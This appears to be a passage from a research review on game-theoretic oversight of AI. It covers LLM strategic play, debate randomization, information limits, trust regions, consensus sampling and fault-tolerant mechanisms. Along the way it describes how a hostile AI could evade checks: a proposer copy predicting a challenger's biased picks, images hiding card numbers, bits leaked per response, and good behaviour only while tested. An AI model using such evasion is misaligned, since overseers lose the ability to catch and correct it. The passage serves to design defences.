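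The estimates assume that the model's other moves are at equilibrium, so they don't measure its total exploitability. They also cover only games small enough to solve. Models differ most in the 16 hardest games, but the researchers could score individual decisions in only two of them.

### Playing against a known opponent

Equilibrium play can also earn less against a weak opponent than another strategy could. One generated game has three cards (a jack, a queen and a king), and the rules reveal who holds the queen, so the other player must hold the jack or the king. In equilibrium, that player bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13, which makes the player with the queen indifferent between calling and folding.

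Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. A player that knew Llama always called would never have bluffed. Astra had the highest rating over all 50 games but was well below average in this one.

Shadarevian and colleagues tested how much it helps a language model to know its opponent's strategy. They had language models write complete strategies as programs, then had other models play against the programs. Three models played the same deals with and without a description of the program's strategy, and they averaged 0.72 chips more per game with the description. The gain was statistically significant only for GPT-5.4.

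In five of these games, the researchers calculated the best and worst possible responses to each program and scored the models from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to 1.02 when it knew the program's strategy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.71 to 1.01. Llama scored 0.53 with or without that knowledge. Some scores are slightly above 1 because of luck in the deals.

This result is direct evidence against assuming maximin play. A maximin player would play the same way whatever it learned about its opponent's strategy, but the two stronger models moved almost all the way to a best response. A debater with the same ability could play a best response to a challenger if it learned which claims the challenger never disputes.

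The evidence that models can discover an opponent's habits is weaker. Zheng and colleagues had their six models play two simple programs. One repeated a winning move and, after a loss, switched to the move that would beat its last one. The models won 4.5 more rounds than it did on average. The other program repeated a losing move and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one would beat. The models won 6.4 fewer rounds than it did, while people won 6.4 more. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tournament of generated games did not test learning over repeated play.

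### Who should draw the random numbers?

Some oversight methods need the unpredictability that language models lack. In block-sensitivity debate, for example, the challenger must pick sub-claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion.

Suppose the challenger should choose evenly among 400 sub-claims, of which a lying proposer has answered 100 falsely. An even choice finds a false answer 25% of the time. Now suppose the challenger picks from the first 40 sub-claims in nine runs out of ten. If the proposer keeps those 40 true, the chance of finding a false answer falls to

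0.1 × 100/360 ≈ 2.8%.

If the same bias is present at three levels of the debate, the chance of catching the liar falls from 1 in 64 to about 1 in 47,000.

The proposer may find these habits easy to predict if it is a copy of the challenger. Foster measured how often two replies from one model to the same prompt agreed. For the row player at the largest prize, they agreed between 90% and 99% of the time, compared with 50% at equilibrium. A proposer could therefore ask itself which sub-claim it would pick as challenger and keep that one true. With the random-number tool, agreement fell to 52% for both Haiku and Luna but stayed at 98% for Gemma.

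In block-sensitivity debate, the challenger doesn't have to judge which mix is best, which is the harder part of Foster's problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* derives the probabilities from a linear program, a type of optimization problem that ordinary software can solve. Foster's results suggest that a model with a random-number tool would usually follow the probabilities it is given.

It is even safer to have a separate program draw the sub-claim and record the draw after the proposer has committed to its answers, so that the challenger can't choose the sub-claim. In Foster's experiment, the models could ask for up to four numbers and ignore them all. They rarely asked for a second, but a challenger that wanted to protect the proposer could keep drawing until it got a harmless sub-claim.

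The same precaution applies to random opening and quantilizers. An overseer who asks a language model to name ten of 100 items to inspect may get a list that another copy of the model can predict. A model that ranks actions for a quantilizer and then picks one itself may pick the same action every time, which can break the quantilizer's cost bound.

### Why card games can't settle how an AI behaves under oversight

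In the generated games, the models were prompted to maximize their expected chips. Good results show that a model can find strong moves when pursuing that goal, but not what other goals it might pursue when an overseer is checking its work, or whether it would give up reward for them.

Bluffing is legitimate in a card game. A model that bluffs with a jack 9 times in 13 is playing correctly, and an overseer can't infer from that rate how often it would lie to her. Refusing to bluff would be weak play and wouldn't be evidence that the model is honest.

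The opponent in these games has no authority over the model and can't retrain it or shut it down. The rules decide who wins, so neither player can gain by misleading a judge. In a debate, by contrast, a false argument can win if the judge makes a mistake, so better play might mean more deception.

An experiment closer to oversight would give a model a task it could do honestly or by cheating, with a known chance of inspection and real effects on its later training. Varying the chance of inspection would show where the model starts to cheat, which would help distinguish a strict maximin player from an expected-value maximizer. However, the model might recognize the test and behave differently when it believed nobody was measuring it.

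## Which guarantees hold whatever the AI does?

An AI that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. Some guarantees don't depend on tests, because the designer has planned for the worst thing the AI could do. Opening items at random has a known chance of catching a bad one, and a quantilizer's limit on expected harm holds however the AI ranks the actions. Designers can get similar protection by limiting what an AI knows or by comparing the outputs of several models. These protections sacrifice part of the benefit that a trustworthy AI would bring.

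### Limiting what the AI knows

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who delegates a risky medical decision to an AI that may share her aims or want the opposite. In the first version, from September 2025, the AI reports how patients' attributes relate to their need for treatment, and the designer acts on the report. In the June 2026 version, the AI picks the patients, but the designer fixes how many it treats. The newer design is at least as good for her, because a hostile AI can no longer change the number of treatments.

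A treatment is worth 1 if it works and −1 if it fails, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of a group would benefit, but not which patients. She can give the AI more information about them, such as scans or genetic markers, without knowing how it relates to the treatment's success. But she can choose information with known limits, such as attributes for which a patient's chance of benefiting is at least 25% whatever the attributes show.

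Let P be a possible relationship between the information and treatment success, and let a be a way of picking patients that meets the fixed number. If U(P, a) is the designer's average payoff, then

worst case = min over P of (min over a of U(P, a)),

best case = max over P of (max over a of U(P, a)).

In the worst case, the AI is hostile and the information is as useful as possible for doing harm. The worst case covers everything the AI is allowed to do, so no AI can push the payoff below it, whatever its goals or decision rule. The *frontier* is the set of payoff pairs for which the designer can't raise one payoff without lowering the other.

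Suppose 40 out of 100 patients would benefit from treatment, and the information could identify them perfectly. An AI that treats 40 patients could pick exactly those 40, or it could pick 40 of the other 60.

| Information | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Unrestricted | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Chance of benefit never below 25% | 20 | 20 | −10 |

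With unrestricted information, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case. Treating fewer patients reduces how much can be lost, but each gain still comes with an equal loss. Fixing the number of patients treated still helps, because a hostile AI with no limit could treat all 60 patients who wouldn't benefit.

Restricting the information improves the exchange rate. In the last row, a helpful AI can find 20 patients who are certain to benefit. Of the other 80, 20 (25%) would also benefit. The worst a hostile AI can do is treat 20 of these 80, of whom five benefit and 15 don't. The designer now gains 2 in the best case for every 1 she risks in the worst.

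The best restriction limits only one kind of information. When a treatment is unlikely to help, the designer should allow information that shows who would clearly benefit, but may limit information that shows who clearly wouldn't, because a hostile AI needs the latter to do the most harm. When a treatment usually helps, the designer should do the opposite.

How much the designer should rely on the AI depends on the weight η she gives the worst case, with 1 − η on the best case. With unrestricted information, she should use the AI only if η is below 50%. If she can choose the restrictions, she should use it for a group in which a share p would benefit whenever

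η < 1 / (1 + 2|p − 1/2|).

The limit is 83% when p is 40% and 56% when p is 10%. A cautious designer should therefore use the AI only for close calls.

All of this assumes the designer is right about what the information can reveal. If the AI could identify patients with no chance of benefiting, treating 20 patients could lose her 20 instead of 10. A capable AI might find patterns that no doctor knew about in a scan. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can find or construct information with whatever limits she wants, and they leave open how to derive those limits from real data.

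A designer can also limit how far an AI's advice moves her. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies an adviser who tells the truth with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. It shows that the decision rule with the best worst-case outcome always has a *trust region*, a range of beliefs the designer is willing to act on. If the region runs from 20% to 80% and the advice would make her 95% sure of something, she acts as if she were 80% sure.

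The paper also calculates how trustworthy the adviser must be for its advice to be worth having. In the treatment example, suppose a fully informed AI can recommend any number of patients. Following an honest AI gains 40 and following a hostile one loses 60, so the advice is worth having only if the probability that the AI is honest is above 60%. The designer would need evidence for that probability, so this guarantee rests partly on an assumption about the AI.

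### Comparing the outputs of several models

Restricting information gives little protection when the AI's output is a long program or an image, because a harmful output can look harmless. For example, a model can hide a message in a picture so that no inspection of the picture can reliably detect it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) relies on the fact that a program can compute how likely a model was to produce a given output. If only one of several models was at all likely to produce it, the output is suspect.

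Their algorithm takes k models, a number s of models assumed to be safe, and a limit of R rounds. It doesn't know which models are the safe ones. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and return the output with a probability equal to this ratio.

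If the algorithm rejects the outputs of all R rounds, it abstains, which means that it returns nothing.

Suppose two safe models and one hostile model are asked for a program. Three possible programs are sound, and one has a hidden flaw.

| Program | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Hostile model | Chance of acceptance if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 0% | 56% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 0% | 56% |
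| C | 19.9% | 19.9% | 0% | 75% |
| Flawed | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.3% |

A model picked at random would return the flawed program about a third of the time. With s = 2 and R = 5, consensus sampling returns it 0.23% of the time and abstains about 8% of the time.

The general bound is

chance of an unsafe output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models,

which is 5 × 0.1% = 0.5% here. To see why it holds, consider the chance that a single round returns a particular output. The algorithm draws the output with the average of all k probabilities and then multiplies by the ratio in step 3, so the result is the average of the s lowest probabilities. That can't exceed the average probability that the safe models give the output, whatever the other models do. Adding up all unsafe outputs and all R rounds gives the bound. It holds for any definition of "unsafe", so the designers don't need to have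 one.

R plays the same role in consensus sampling as 1/q does in a quantilizer. But a quantilizer's designers have to know which distribution to trust, while consensus sampling only requires that enough of the models are safe.

### The price of consensus

The algorithm abstains often if the safe models rarely agree. Kalai and colleagues measure agreement by *overlap*. For two safe models, this is the sum over all outputs of the lower of their two probabilities, which is 80% in the example. With two safe models out of three, the chance of abstaining is at most

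(1 − overlap/2)^R.

If the overlap is only 20%, this is 0.9^R, so the algorithm may need 44 rounds to bring abstention below 1%. The limit on risk is then 44 times the safe models' own risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk.

Long answers are likely to have low overlap, because small differences in wording or punctuation between two harmless models can add up until neither is likely to produce the other's text. Overlap is more likely for yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. Kalai and colleagues suggest increasing overlap by having large models write short hints for a small trusted model, which then writes the answer.

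A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources of pictures. Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. The algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the test doesn't show how often the algorithm would abstain with independently trained models.

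*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. After R rejections, it returns one of the rejected outputs. Its risk is at most

R × average risk of the safe models + (chance that all R rounds fail) × (chance that the fallback is unsafe).

The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But in the example with five rounds, all five fail together about 8% of the time, so this term could be far larger than the original limit of 0.5%. Abstaining keeps the risk low when the models disagree.

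A guarantee that limits risk to a multiple of the safe models' risk is useful only if the safe models' risk is tiny. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) gave the example of models that users can trick into harmful answers 5% of the time. Ten times that is 50%, which leaves little protection. Tricks that work on one model often work on others, so the designers may not have s safe models. The method is better suited to harms that a safe model would almost never cause by accident, such as a hidden message.

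The bound also applies to each prompt separately. A hostile model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10. Each hidden card number in the experiment took 67 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out leaking an entire card number over 20 responses.

### Rules for players who reason badly

Economists have also designed rules for players who care about their payoffs but may reason badly. The guarantees these rules provide depend on how the players behave, but they require a weaker assumption than maximin or equilibrium play.

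*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) strengthens the idea of a dominant strategy. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if its worst outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of any deviation, judged from the point where the two first differ. A player can recognize such a strategy without thinking through each case separately.

Auctions show the difference. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder's dominant strategy is to bid what the item is worth to her. But this isn't obvious, because a higher bid might win the item for almost nothing, and an honest bid might lose. In an auction with a rising price, she only has to stay in until the price reaches that value, because leaving earlier gains her nothing and staying until then can't lose her money.

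The distinction matters for an AI that thinks its choice is linked to how others behave. Consider a checking game with these payoffs for the AI:

| | Checker careful | Checker careless |
|---|---|---|
| AI honest | 2 | 4 |
| AI lies | 0 | 3 |

Honesty is dominant, but an AI would still lie if it believed that honest answers tend to meet careful checkers and lies tend to meet careless ones, because it would then compare a payoff of 2 for honesty with 3 for lying. If the payoff for an uncaught lie were only 1, honesty would be obviously dominant, and the AI would be honest even with that belief.

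In the earlier case of two debating copies whose plans share a flaw, reporting the flaw is also dominant but not obviously dominant.

Obvious dominance is hard to achieve, and Ferraioli and Ventre (2020) note in *Approximation Guarantee of OSP Mechanisms* that requiring it limits what designers can accomplish. If an overseer sometimes misses lies, obvious dominance requires that even a successful lie leave the AI no better off than the worst result of honesty.

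A less demanding approach is *implementation in undominated strategies*. The designer assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies, and she makes sure that every combination of the remaining strategies leads to an acceptable result. Suppose an AI's checker may be careful or careless. The AI's reward for honesty is 2 with either checker. Its reward for exaggerating is 1 with a careful checker and 3 with a careless one, and its reward for fabricating results is 0 with a careful checker and 1 with a careless one. Honesty dominates fabrication, so the designer can rule out fabrication without knowing what the AI believes about the checker. She can't rule out exaggeration, so she has to make sure that it does little harm.

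*Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* shows that a designer can sometimes do better with rules that are harder to play, although she can no longer predict exactly what the players will do.

Some players may not respond to payoffs at all. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, allows up to k players to be faulty and behave in any way, and nobody knows which players these are. Each non-faulty player needs a strategy that is a best response to the other non-faulty players, whoever the faulty ones are and whatever they do.

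Suppose five AI reviewers vote on whether a program is safe, and each earns a reward for agreeing with the majority. At most one is faulty. If the other sound reviewers tell the truth, each sound reviewer does best to tell the truth too, because at least three others already do, and three is a majority. But if all the sound reviewers lie, each of them does best to keep lying. Eliaz looks for rules under which every equilibrium leads to a result the designer wants, and this vote would not meet that requirement.

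Eliaz proves that such rules exist for a broad class of goals if all n players have the same information and fewer than n/2 − 1 of them are faulty. Tolerating one faulty player therefore takes at least five players, and tolerating two takes at least seven. The result would help little with five copies of one AI model, because a flaw in the model would probably make all five faulty.

### Which of these methods are in use for AI?

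Kalai and colleagues have run consensus sampling on an actual image model. *Friend or Foe* and *Robust Trust* are about AI but remain theoretical.

Designers who control an AI's rewards could try to make honesty obviously dominant, or at least make the worst lies dominated. Eliaz's approach could suit a panel of independently built AI reviewers. Economists who design rules for AI agents have mostly made stronger assumptions. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, allow an AI's goals and abilities to be unknown but assume it responds to incentives. They leave for future work the problem of finding rules that work in every equilibrium and rely on little knowledge of the AI. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) calls their framework the closest existing one for AI agents and studies agents that act over time.

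### Does planning for the worst AI waste a good one?

The main objection to worst-case design is that most of its cost falls on AIs that would have behaved well. Suppose the designer in the treatment example is 95% sure that the AI shares her aims, and unrestricted information would identify perfectly who benefits. Letting the AI treat 40 patients is then worth

0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 40 = 36

on average. The restricted version with 20 patients is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 10 = 18.5, so the precaution costs about half the value. It is better on average only if she is less than 60% sure of the AI.

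*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) argues that trusting an AI with every possible decision would require almost perfect alignment. But delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational even if the AI is significantly misaligned, because it may be more accurate than a person or have better options. A designer who considers only the worst case would refuse to delegate in these situations.

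Stronger assumptions about the AI can bring much larger benefits. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' models, the AI's preferred action is b higher than the ideal one, and its loss is the square of the distance between the action it takes and the one it prefers. If the designer subtracts 2b from the AI's reward for each unit of action, the AI chooses exactly the ideal action, so she gets the full value of its knowledge despite its bias.

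Someone has to verify these assumptions. If the designer thinks b is 3 and it is really 5, the AI's action will be 2 too high. If the AI acts from habit, the reward may have no immediate effect.

In a more elaborate scheme by Bergemann and colleagues, an error can do more damage. A weaker AI observes a stronger AI's bias and picks the stronger AI's reward from a menu. The ideal action is between 0 and 1, and the stronger AI always takes it if the weaker AI reports the bias accurately. To deter misreporting, the menu makes the stronger AI take an extreme action, outside that range, in some cases where the report is wrong. Even if the weaker AI underestimates the bias by 0.1 through an honest mistake, the stronger AI takes an extreme action 10% of the time.

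The 95% figure in the treatment example also needs evidence, and an AI that hides its aims could supply misleading evidence. Treating many patients doesn't spread the risk, because if hospitals everywhere use the same AI, a 5% chance that it is hostile is a 5% chance of harm in all of them at once.

Worst-case guarantees also rest on assumptions, but many of these concern things the designers control. Designers can count how many patients an AI treats and make sure that a random draw is random. It is harder to be sure what an AI could learn from a scan. Consensus sampling also needs some models to be safe, but that is easier to establish than the safety of one particular model, provided the models don't share the same flaws.

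The designer could also start with strict limits and relax them as evidence comes in, which Fudenberg and Liang suggest studying as an extension of their model. In the restricted version of the example, a helpful AI could treat 20 patients successfully, while a hostile one doing its worst would succeed with only about five. The designer could therefore tell the two apart after a single round, unless the hostile AI chose its patients well until the designer lifted the limits.
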